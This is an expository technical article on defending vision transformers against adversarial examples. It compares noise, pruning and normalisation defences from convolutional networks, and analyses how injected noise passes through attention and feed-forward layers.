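# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers: defending feed-forward layers and defending attention layers

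## What is inside a vision transformer, and what does it mean to defend its activations?

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image classifier that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors. Before 2020, most image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and so combine neighbouring pixels first. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from machine translation, to images and showed that it could match or beat the best convolutional networks if it was first trained on at least 14 million images. Larger systems now use vision transformers to process images. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and LLaVA, a visual assistant that uses CLIP's image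 encoder, as examples.

As with convolutional networks, small, carefully chosen changes to an image's pixels can make a vision transformer misclassify it, even though the image looks unchanged to a person. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) lists this brittleness among the architecture's poorly characterised failure modes. One family of defences modifies the activations, which are the numbers passed between layers, by adding random noise or by deleting, capping or rescaling some of them. Most of these methods were developed for convolutional networks. Transformers have different parts, and the effect of the same noise depends on which part it is added to.

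### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" model with patches 16 pixels wide. It splits a three-colour image of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers each. The patch embedding, a learned 768 × 768 matrix $E$, turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. (Patches and tokens have the same length here by coincidence; in the "Large" model, tokens have 1,024 numbers.) The model puts a classification token in front of the 196 patch tokens. This token doesn't represent a patch and starts with the same learned values for every image. The model then adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens, because the later layers don't otherwise take account of where a patch came from.

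Twelve blocks follow, all of the same form. Let $z$ be the table of 197 tokens, one per row. A block computes

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(z')),$$

where Attn is the attention layer, FF the feed-forward layer (papers also call it the MLP block) and LN layer normalisation. LN takes each token separately, subtracts the mean of its 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned constants. If all entries of a token double, the output of LN stays practically the same. After the last block the model normalises the classification token once more, and a linear layer turns it into 1,000 scores, the logits, one for each class of the ImageNet collection. The highest logit is the answer.

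The terms $z$ and $z'$ outside the brackets are the skip connections. They carry each layer's input forward unchanged, so the tokens after block twelve equal the initial tokens plus the outputs of twelve attention layers and twelve feed-forward layers. A defence that changes one layer's output changes one term of that sum.

The same formulas also imply that the classification token receives information about the image, including the attacker's change, only through attention layers. This is because the token starts out identical for every image and the feed-forward layer processes each token separately.

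### The attention layer

Write $u_i = \mathrm{LN}(z_i)$ for the normalised token number $i$. The attention layer of ViT-B/16 has twelve heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ of size 768 × 64. One head computes, for every token, a query $q_i = u_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = u_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = u_i W_V$, and from these

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

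Here $d = 64$ is the width of the head, $s_{ij}$ is the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$, and the sums run over all 197 tokens. The middle formula, the softmax, makes the weights positive and sum to one for each $i$, so $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. The layer joins the twelve heads' outputs into a vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers and multiplies it by a final learned matrix, $W_O$.

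The softmax magnifies differences between scores. A score that is 1 higher than another gets 2.7 times the weight, and a score that is 5 higher gets about 148 times the weight. This is why the division by $\sqrt{d}$ matters. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) point out that the dot product of two vectors with $d$ independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 has variance $d$. They suspected that without the division, large scores would make the softmax's gradients nearly zero.

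A change in token $j$ affects a head's output in two ways. It changes the value $v_j$, which is multiplied by $a_{ij}$ in the sum, and this effect is linear as long as the attention weights stay fixed. It also changes the scores and therefore the weights themselves, which affects the output nonlinearly.

Attention heads differ in how far across the image they average. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 128 images and a model with 16 heads to measure the mean distance in the image between a token and the tokens it draws on. In the early layers, some heads drew on much of the image and others on a small area around the token. In the second half of the network, most heads averaged over a wide area.

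### The feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer widens a token, bends it and narrows it again:

$$\mathrm{FF}(u_i) = \mathrm{GELU}(u_i W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2 .$$

Here $u_i$ is the normalised token after the attention step, $\mathrm{LN}(z'_i)$. $W_1$ is a 768 × 3,072 matrix, $W_2$ is a 3,072 × 768 matrix, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. GELU acts on each of the 3,072 hidden values separately. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines it as $\mathrm{GELU}(t) = t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$. It sends 3 to almost exactly 3, 1 to 0.84, −1 to −0.16 and −3 to nearly 0. GELU is a smoothed version of the ReLU, $\max(0, t)$, which the original transformer of Vaswani and colleagues used here.

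The feed-forward layer processes each of the 197 tokens separately, using the same weights for all of them. It has about 4.7 million weights per block, compared with 2.4 million in the attention layer.

### Attacks, budgets and accuracies

Let $x$ be an image that the model classifies correctly as $y$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ that the model classifies as something other than $y$ and that lies within a stated distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, called the attacker's budget. Under an L∞ budget, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under an L2 budget, the Euclidean length of $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of squared changes) may not exceed $\varepsilon$. L∞ and L2 budgets are not directly comparable. On a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by 0.031 (about 8 grey levels of 255) gives $\delta$ an L2 length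 of 12.

In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a standard adversary:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

$L$ is the classification loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the budget. PGD with a badly chosen step size or loss can fail on a model that is easy to fool. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, another gradient attack (FAB) and a query attack (Square, with 5,000 queries). They tested more than 50 published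 models, and in all but two cases AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, the gap exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack has become the common standard, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had scored more than 120 defended models with it by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

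In a query attack, the attacker submits images and receives only the model's outputs. Square changes random square regions of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. NES estimates the gradient from the outputs for many randomly perturbed copies of the image. SignHunt tries to recover only the sign of each gradient entry, flipping groups of signs at a time.

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy the share under a stated attack and budget. For an undefended ViT-B/16, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, measured a clean accuracy of 75.7% on ImageNet. On 1,000 images under attack they found:

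| L∞ budget | In grey levels (of 255) | Robust accuracy, PGD with 40 steps | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.9% | 0.0% |

A change of less than one grey level per pixel defeats the model on most images. An attack can only give an upper limit on robustness, and the two attack columns show that at a budget of 0.003 the weaker attack's estimate is almost three times the stronger one's.

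Researchers disagree about whether undefended vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, Shao and colleagues found 48.1% accuracy for ViT-S/16 and at most 16.7% for any purely convolutional network. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also ranked the transformers higher, on 1,000 ImageNet images. However, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) tested six attacks and concluded that single vision transformers are just as vulnerable as convolutional networks to a white-box attacker. The budget may explain part of the disagreement, since at 0.01 nearly every model that Shao and colleagues tested fell to zero accuracy, so the architectures could no longer be distinguished.

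### When robustness is only apparent

A defence causes gradient masking when it leaves the attacker without useful gradients even though adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein describe a model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, whose logits were so large that the gradient came out as zero for almost every pixel value. As a result, PGD achieved little. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradients and lowered the measured robustness, without changing any of the model's decisions. A defence that rescales activations could similarly make a model look more robust than it is by accident.

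Random noise causes a related problem for the attacker, because each run of the network gives a different gradient. The attacker can overcome this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which means running the network many times and following the average gradient. With $n$ independent runs, the random part of that average shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred runs remove nine tenths of it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this and related techniques on nine defences from one conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obstructed gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

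The same paper lists signs that should raise suspicion, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, a query attack that beats a white-box attack, and a model that still classifies some images correctly when the attacker may change them by any amount.

### Three places to put a defence

An activation is any number that the network computes on the way from pixels to logits. An activation-level defence changes some of these numbers by noise, pruning, clipping or rescaling, without changing the input image. The simplest version replaces a layer's output $F(u)$ with $F(u) + \xi$, where the injected noise $\xi$ consists of random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn anew for each image.

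Other defences clean the input by denoising or randomly transforming the image, then pass the result to an unchanged network. Randomised smoothing, which also belongs to this group, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer. This gives a statistical guarantee that no perturbation up to a certain L2 size changes that answer. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are both classified correctly and covered by the guarantee at a given size. Shao and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 39.7% at an L2 radius of 0.5 for ViT-S/16, using noise of standard deviation 0.25 and a trained denoiser in front of the network. Without the denoiser, the model's accuracy on such noisy images was only 5%, since noise can sharply reduce the accuracy of a network that has never trained with it.

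At the first layer, adding noise to the activations is much like adding noise to the input. The patch embedding is linear, so noise on the pixels is multiplied by the embedding matrix $E$ and added to the tokens. In ViT-B/16, $E$ is square, and if it is invertible, any noise on the patch tokens at this point is equivalent to some noise on the image.

Adversarial training changes the weights and leaves the computation as it was. Mądry and colleagues state it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

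$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. In practice one attacks each training image with PGD and trains on the result. The method held up where others fell. Athalye and colleagues list 47% robust accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031, and found no sign of obstructed gradients. It also works on vision transformers, as Shao and colleagues confirmed. Since it acts on the weights, a defender can combine it with injected noise, and then it takes a separate measurement to tell which of the two does the work.

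Inside an attention layer, a defender can disturb the scores $s_{ij}$, the values $v_j$ or the layer's output. In a feed-forward layer, the defender can disturb the 3,072 hidden values or the 768 outputs of each token. Noise on the hidden values of token $i$ affects only that token until the next attention layer, whereas noise on a value $v_j$ reaches every token immediately, scaled by $a_{ij}$. If noise is added to all the values, each output $o_i$ contains a weighted average of 197 noise terms, which partly cancel.

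The same $\sigma$ can thus disturb the two layers quite differently, both when an attacker looks for a gradient and when clean images pass through. Does a defence that protected a convolutional network still protect a transformer, and does it matter which of the two layers it is applied to?

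## How do activation-level defences work in convolutional networks, and what do they assume?

Whether a defence still works in a transformer depends partly on how well it protected the convolutional network. Most activation-level defences date from 2017 to 2022, and later attacks removed much of the robustness that their designers had measured. The accuracies from those years are therefore mainly of historical interest, but the designs still matter because defences for transformers reuse them.

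### Noise before every convolution

Random Self-Ensemble, which some later papers call RobustNet, adds Gaussian noise to the input of every convolution. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, proposed it. If $h$ is the input to a convolution with filters $W$, the layer computes

$$W * (h + \xi), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

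with new noise in every run. The network trains with the noise switched on. To classify an image $x$, it runs $n$ times, adds up the class probabilities and picks the class $k$ with the largest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{\xi_j}(x)_k .$$

Clean accuracy stops improving at about ten runs. Liu and colleagues used 50 in their main experiments.

The noise could help in two ways. It disturbs the gradient that the attacker follows, and it changes what the network learns. For small $\sigma$, a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss $\ell$ around the noise-free activations gives

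$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h + \xi)] \approx \ell(h) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_h^2\, \ell(h)\big).$$

The first-order term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. Training on the noisy loss therefore penalises curvature and favours weights for which the loss is flatter around each image. Liu and colleagues equate this with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss can change. That step assumes a convex loss, and the loss of a deep network generally isn't convex. It is important to distinguish the flatter loss from the disturbed gradient, because the flatter loss would remain even after an attacker averaged out the disturbance.

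Liu and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for an image $x'$ that minimises $\|x' - x\|^2 + c\, g(x')$, where $g$ penalises images that the model still classifies correctly. A larger $c$ makes the attack accept larger changes. They adapted the attack to the randomness of the network and found:

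| $c$ | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with Random Self-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.03 | 8.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.06 | 5.1% | 79.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 34.8% |

Adversarial training with PGD did slightly better on the same test but took about ten times as long. The noise had to be present during training. When Liu and colleagues added it to a VGG-16 that had trained without it, accuracy on clean images fell to about 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

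### Tuning the noise layer by layer

The noise in these experiments had a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before all the others, for pixel values between 0 and 1. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) use the standard deviation of the inputs to each convolutional layer as a guide to choosing such values. When the noise is about as large as the standard deviation of the activations it perturbs, a network must be trained with that noise to reach reasonable accuracy. They set the noise separately for the first layer and the inner layers, keeping 0.2 and 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and using 0.08 and 0.07 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

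Where noise was added affected robustness more than the kind of noise. On VGG-16 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, adding noise before every convolution gave higher robust accuracy than adding it only before the first layer (at noise levels of 0.2 or 0.3) or only in the inner layers (at 0.1). Dziedzic and Krishnan concluded that noise in a single layer, as in the certified defence PixelDP, is ineffective in practice. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise gave the same robustness under 40-step PGD.

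They also attacked the tuned defence with EOT, which averages gradients over many random runs. On ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with skip connections and 88% clean accuracy, averaging over ten runs lowered robust accuracy by about 10% compared with plain PGD, and further runs made little difference. Part of the measured robustness therefore came from gradient masking. The rest could come from the flatter loss or from gradients that remain misleading after averaging, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

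### Noise with a learned scale

Choosing $\sigma$ by hand for every layer is laborious. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, introduced, leaves the choice to training. It replaces each number $v_i$ in a layer by

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha\, \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of all the numbers $v_i$ in that layer and $\alpha$ is a learned factor, one per layer, that starts at 0.25.

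The $v_i$ can be activations, but the default version perturbs the weights, which changes the activations too. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that $(W + \eta)h = Wh + \eta h$, so weight noise adds a term $\eta h$ to what the next layer receives, and this term grows with the size of $h$. Since a convolution applies the same filter everywhere, one draw of weight noise distorts the filter in the same way at every position of the image.

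Under ordinary training, $\alpha$ shrank below 0.01 in every layer of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, because the noise only raised the loss. PGD then reduced accuracy to zero. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined PNI with adversarial training, weighting the losses on clean and attacked images equally. In the first five layers, $\alpha$ then settled between 0.05 and 0.77, and in the other fifteen at 0.033 or less. This worked only if the noise was also on while the adversarial training images were computed. Without it, $\alpha$ again fell close to zero in all layers but one, where it diverged, and accuracy under PGD was 18%. This suggests that $\alpha$ stayed above zero because the noise hindered the attack, though the diverging layer complicates the comparison.

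The main results on ResNet-20, for PGD with seven steps and an L∞ budget of 0.031, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, noise on | Under PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 83.8% | no noise | 39.1% |
| With PNI on weights | 84.9% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| With PNI on layer outputs | 85.2% | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| With PNI on layer inputs | 84.7% | 43.6% | 33.5% |

With the noise turned off, the PNI models are less robust than the model trained without noise. Rakin and colleagues repeated the test for weight noise on wider and deeper networks, and the result held for six of the seven networks tested in all. Training with noise had therefore not made the weights themselves more robust in most networks.

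Rakin and colleagues nevertheless rejected gradient masking as the main explanation, because PNI showed none of the five warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had listed and kept its advantage when PGD ran for 100 steps. However, each of those steps followed the gradient of a single noisy run. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a noisy sign moves a pixel as far as a reliable one, and adding steps does not replace averaging the gradient over several noisy runs at each step.

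The evidence on whether to perturb weights or activations is mixed. Weight noise was about two percentage points ahead of activation noise in the table. But Dziedzic and Krishnan compared fixed noise without adversarial training and found activation noise clearly more robust. They attribute this partly to activations spreading about ten times as widely as weights and so tolerating more noise. In a network trained without noise, weight noise of standard deviation 0.02 reduced the classifier to guessing.

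### Random pruning of activations

Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP) deletes activations at random and tends to spare the large ones. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, designed it for networks that have already finished training. For a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_a$, it computes the probabilities

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

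and draws $r$ times from this distribution, with replacement. Activations that never come up become zero. The others become

$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{h_j}{1 - (1 - p_j)^r}.$$

The denominator is the probability that activation $j$ is sampled at least once, so the expected value of $\tilde{h}_j$ equals $h_j$. This is why a defender can apply SAP to a trained network without retraining it.

If $r$ equals the number of activations $a$, and $a$ is large, an activation of average size survives with probability 63%. An activation ten times as large almost always survives, while one a tenth as large survives in 9.5% of runs and is then multiplied by about 10.5 in the rescaling. SAP therefore also acts as zero-mean noise, with variance $h_j^2 (1 - q_j)/q_j$, where $q_j$ is the survival probability. Unlike the noise in Random Self-Ensemble, its noise depends on the activation, and an activation of exactly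 zero receives none.

*Defensive dropout* is a simpler related defence. According to *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), it drops activations with equal probability regardless of size, during both training and testing. Dhillon and colleagues tested ordinary dropout in both settings and found no additional robustness.

An undefended ResNet-20 classified 89.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 66.3% when a one-step attack could change each pixel by one grey level, and to 56.4% at two grey levels. Used alone, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) raised accuracy against small perturbations. Added to an adversarially trained network, it made little difference against small perturbations but raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points at 16 grey levels and 7.9 at 32.

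### Random normalisation and random filters

Other defences randomise a component of the network instead of adding noise to its output. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel $c$ (the output of one filter across the image):

$$\mathrm{BN}(h_c) = \gamma_c\, \frac{h_c - \mu_c}{s_c} + \beta_c .$$

During training, $\mu_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over the current batch of images. At test time they are constants stored from training. A random normalisation layer randomly chooses which mean and standard deviation to use, such as those of the channel over many images, the channel in the current image alone, or a group of channels. In *Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer*, Gong, Dong and colleagues say the purpose is to reduce transferability, meaning that an adversarial image computed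 under one random choice should work less well under another.

Random filters apply the same idea to the convolution. In each run the layer draws some or all of its filters at random and computes $R * h$ in place of $W * h$. A short calculation explains why this need not destroy the image. Let $u$ be the vector of activations under the filter window, and let $R$ contain $m$ random filters with independent entries of mean 0 and variance $1/m$. Then

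$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ru\|^2 = \|u\|^2 .$$

On average, the random filters preserve squared lengths and therefore squared distances between patches. With enough filters, later layers can still distinguish patches if they were trained on such outputs.

Two normalisation options in each of 20 layers give about a million possible networks. This alone doesn't stop EOT, because an attacker can sample the options just as the defender does. The error of the averaged gradient depends on how much the gradients differ between networks and on the number of runs, not on how many networks are possible.

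### How averaging defeated random pruning

Dhillon and colleagues themselves described the attack that later broke SAP. They noted that an attacker who knows the defence should follow the sign of the expected gradient over all pruning patterns, and can estimate that gradient by sampling. In most of their tests, however, the attacker took only one step. They tried an iterative version against one model and remarked that it needed much more computation and was noisier than an attack on an unpruned network.

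Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this averaging in an iterative attack, drawing new pruning patterns at every step. In a later version of their paper, Liu and colleagues cite the result for several defences, including SAP, and report that accuracy under such attacks can be nearly zero.

SAP's construction helps explain this. The rescaling keeps the mean of every activation unchanged. If the following layers were linear, the average output and gradient over many pruning patterns would equal those of the unpruned network. Real networks are only roughly linear over small changes, so the match is approximate. But SAP leaves the weights unchanged, and an attacker who averages out the pruning is attacking something close to the original undefended model.

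PNI differs in this respect, since it trains the weights together with the noise. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested whether that makes its gains real. They trained ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it with ten PGD steps and five restarts, with and without averaging over 25 runs. For adversarial training and attacks at a budget of 4 grey levels they found:

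| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | nothing to average |
| PNI on weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| PNI on layer outputs | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

Both kinds of noise seem to help under plain PGD, but under EOT both models with noise are six to eight percentage points less robust than the network without it. The same reversal appeared at a budget of 2 grey levels. This may be because the noise also weakened the attacks used in adversarial training, so the network trained on easier images. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but the higher clean accuracy fits it.

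PNI had passed the five-sign checklist, which several other papers had also relied on. One of the signs is that a query attack beats a white-box attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan's work suggests that a random network may not show this sign because its noise can disable the query attack too. The Boundary attack, for example, is a query attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original. Against Random Self-Ensemble, only about 20% of its starting images were still misclassified when the network ran again, so comparing it with a white-box attack revealed little. The randomised feature defence deliberately adds noise to hidden features to defend against query attacks.

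Popovic and colleagues recommend adding expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks to any test for gradient masking. They also require a randomised defence to outperform the same network without noise, including under EOT. They warn that even these checks may not expose every case of gradient masking.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, measured how attacks shift the activations of one layer, then injected Gaussian noise with the same covariance, so that the noise is largest in the directions in which attacks shift activations most. They froze the layers up to that point and retrained the later ones. In a small convolutional network for greyscale pictures of clothing, under a self-tuning version of PGD with a budget of 0.16 (about 41 grey levels), accuracy was 33% with this structured noise, 4% with independent noise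 of the same overall variance and 0% with no noise. In a separate test using PGD with a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 74% with adversarial training and 57% with structured noise. Their description of the attacks doesn't include averaging over the noise, so the gain from structured noise may shrink under EOT, as it did for PNI.

### What a transformer changes

Defences for convolutional networks could rely on batch normalisation, ReLU activations, and convolutions that mix nearby pixels with fixed weights. A vision transformer's attention layers have none of these, and its feed-forward layers have only the fixed weights.

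Of these defences, random normalisation depends most on batch normalisation. Gong and colleagues, who propose random tokens inside attention instead, consider random normalisation not very suitable for vision transformers because these mainly use layer normalisation, which can handle inputs of varying length. Varying length is a weak objection for an image classifier, since ViT-B/16 always processes 197 tokens. Retraining is the more practical obstacle, though only an engineering one. The pretrained weights were trained with layer normalisation, so a defender who wants to switch at random between several kinds of normalisation would have to retrain the model to work with all of them, and vision transformers need a lot of training data.

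Layer normalisation also changes how additive noise behaves. At test time, batch normalisation divides by a stored constant, so it rescales injected noise in the same way for every image. Layer normalisation instead divides by the standard deviation of each token. If a token's entries have standard deviation $s_i$ and the defender adds independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the divisor grows from $s_i$ to roughly $\sqrt{s_i^2 + \sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = s_i$, the original signal after normalisation shrinks to about 71% of its size without noise. Tokens with a smaller spread lose more. The tuning rule of Dziedzic and Krishnan therefore can't carry over unchanged to noise added before layer normalisation, but the defender can add the noise afterwards, where learned constants set the scale.

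ReLU sets all negative inputs to exactly zero, so SAP never draws those units. GELU turns most negative inputs into small negative numbers, which SAP can draw because its sampling probabilities depend on absolute values. The effect is modest. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average absolute output is 0.40 for both functions, and about 15% of SAP's draws under GELU would go to units that ReLU would switch off. A defender could compensate with more draws or a small threshold, so this is again an engineering obstacle in the feed-forward layer. The attention layer contains no ReLU or GELU, and a defender would first have to decide what to prune there.

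The third property is harder to replace. A convolution adds up nearby activations with weights that are the same for every image. If each input carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in one output value has variance

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{q} W_q^2 ,$$

where $q$ runs over all entries of the filter. A defender can calculate this once, and apart from the borders it holds for every position in every image. In attention, the formula for a head's output has the same shape, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, but the weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the image. The same $\sigma$ therefore produces different amounts of output noise for different images. If the noise enters before the queries and keys, it alters the weights as well, and so does the attacker's perturbation.

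In attention, no single $\sigma$ can reproduce the fixed relation between injected noise and output noise that a convolution provides, so the tuning rules fail there in principle. This doesn't prove that noise in attention protects less. The feed-forward layer, by contrast, has fixed weights, and its two matrices act on every token in the same way. Each matrix is therefore a convolution with a filter of width one, and the variance formula still holds for it.

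## What does softmax attention do to injected noise?

A softmax attention head computes a weighted average of many numbers, which is usually less noisy than the numbers themselves. How much noise the head removes depends mainly on how evenly it spreads its weights and where the noise enters. Most of this follows from the attention formula, and there are few measurements in trained vision transformers.

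### Noise on the values

Suppose a defender adds independent noise $\xi_j$, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry, to each value vector $v_j$ and leaves the attention weights alone. The head's output for token $i$ becomes

$$\sum_j a_{ij}(v_j + \xi_j) = o_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,\xi_j .$$

The variances of independent terms add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The noise in every entry of the output therefore has variance

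$$\sigma^2 \sum_j a_{ij}^2 .$$

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, derive the same formula for transformers that generate images. They call the sum of squared weights a "data-adaptive kernel norm" because it plays the same role in attention as the sum of squared filter entries does in a convolution.

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the sum of their squares lies between 1/197 and 1. Its reciprocal is the effective number of tokens,

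$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_{ij}^2},$$

and the output noise has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}$. If a head spreads its weight evenly over $m$ tokens and ignores the rest, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals $m$. The table gives calculated values for a head that favours one of the 197 tokens and spreads the remaining weight evenly over the other 196.

| Weight on the favoured token | Its lead in score | Noise left in the output | Effective number of tokens |
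|---|---|---|---|
| 1/197 (uniform attention) | 0 | 0.07σ | 197 |
| 0.10 | 3.1 | 0.12σ | 71 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 0.26σ | 15 |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 0.50σ | 4 |
| 0.90 | 7.5 | 0.90σ | 1.2 |

When one token gets half the attention weight, nearly all of the remaining noise comes from that token. The other 196 tokens share the other half, and their noise almost cancels out.

Lim and colleagues report filter norms of 0.20 and 0.15 in two downsampling convolutions of the image generator SDXL. To reduce noise equally well, an attention head would need an effective number of about 24 and 44 tokens, respectively.

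No single noise level suits every head. To get output noise of size $\sigma$ from a head with uniform attention, the defender has to add noise of size $14\sigma$ to the values. If another head in the same layer gives half its weight to one token, its output then contains noise of $7\sigma$ from that token. Setting a separate noise level for each head would help only if each head's attention were about equally broad in every image.

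Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distance, which doesn't determine the effective number of tokens. A head that splits its weight between two opposite corners of the image averages over a long distance but only over two tokens. Training with noise can also change the effective number. According to *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), fine-tuning a vision transformer with Gaussian noise made its attention more uniform across patches. If this effect is general, a network trained with injected noise also learns to average more of it away, so a defender should measure the effective number after training.

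### Noise on the scores

Adding the same number $c$ to all scores of one query has no effect, because the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c}\sum_l e^{s_{il}}} = a_{ij}.$$

Score noise therefore matters only to the extent that it differs between the tokens being averaged. Suppose each score receives independent Gaussian noise $\eta_{ij}$ with mean 0 and variance $t^2$. The output then moves from $o_i$ to $\tilde o_i$, and

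$$\tilde{o}_i - o_i = \frac{\sum_j a_{ij}\, e^{\eta_{ij}}\,(v_j - o_i)}{\sum_l a_{il}\, e^{\eta_{il}}} .$$

The factors $e^{\eta_{ij}}$ are log-normal, with mean $e^{t^2/2}$ and variance $e^{t^2}(e^{t^2}-1)$. If many tokens share the weight, the denominator stays close to its mean. *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (2026) uses the same step when it replaces averages of log-normal softmax terms by their expected values. The numerator has mean zero, because the weighted deviations $a_{ij}(v_j - o_i)$ sum to zero. Dividing its variance by the squared mean of the denominator gives, for each entry of the output,

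$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{o}_i) \approx \big(e^{t^2}-1\big)\sum_j a_{ij}^2\,(v_j - o_i)^2 .$$

The effect of independent score noise also depends on the squared attention weights, so broad attention averages it out. With uniform attention over 197 tokens whose values have standard deviation $D$, score noise of $t = 0.5$ moves the output by about $0.04D$, and $t = 1$ by about $0.09D$.

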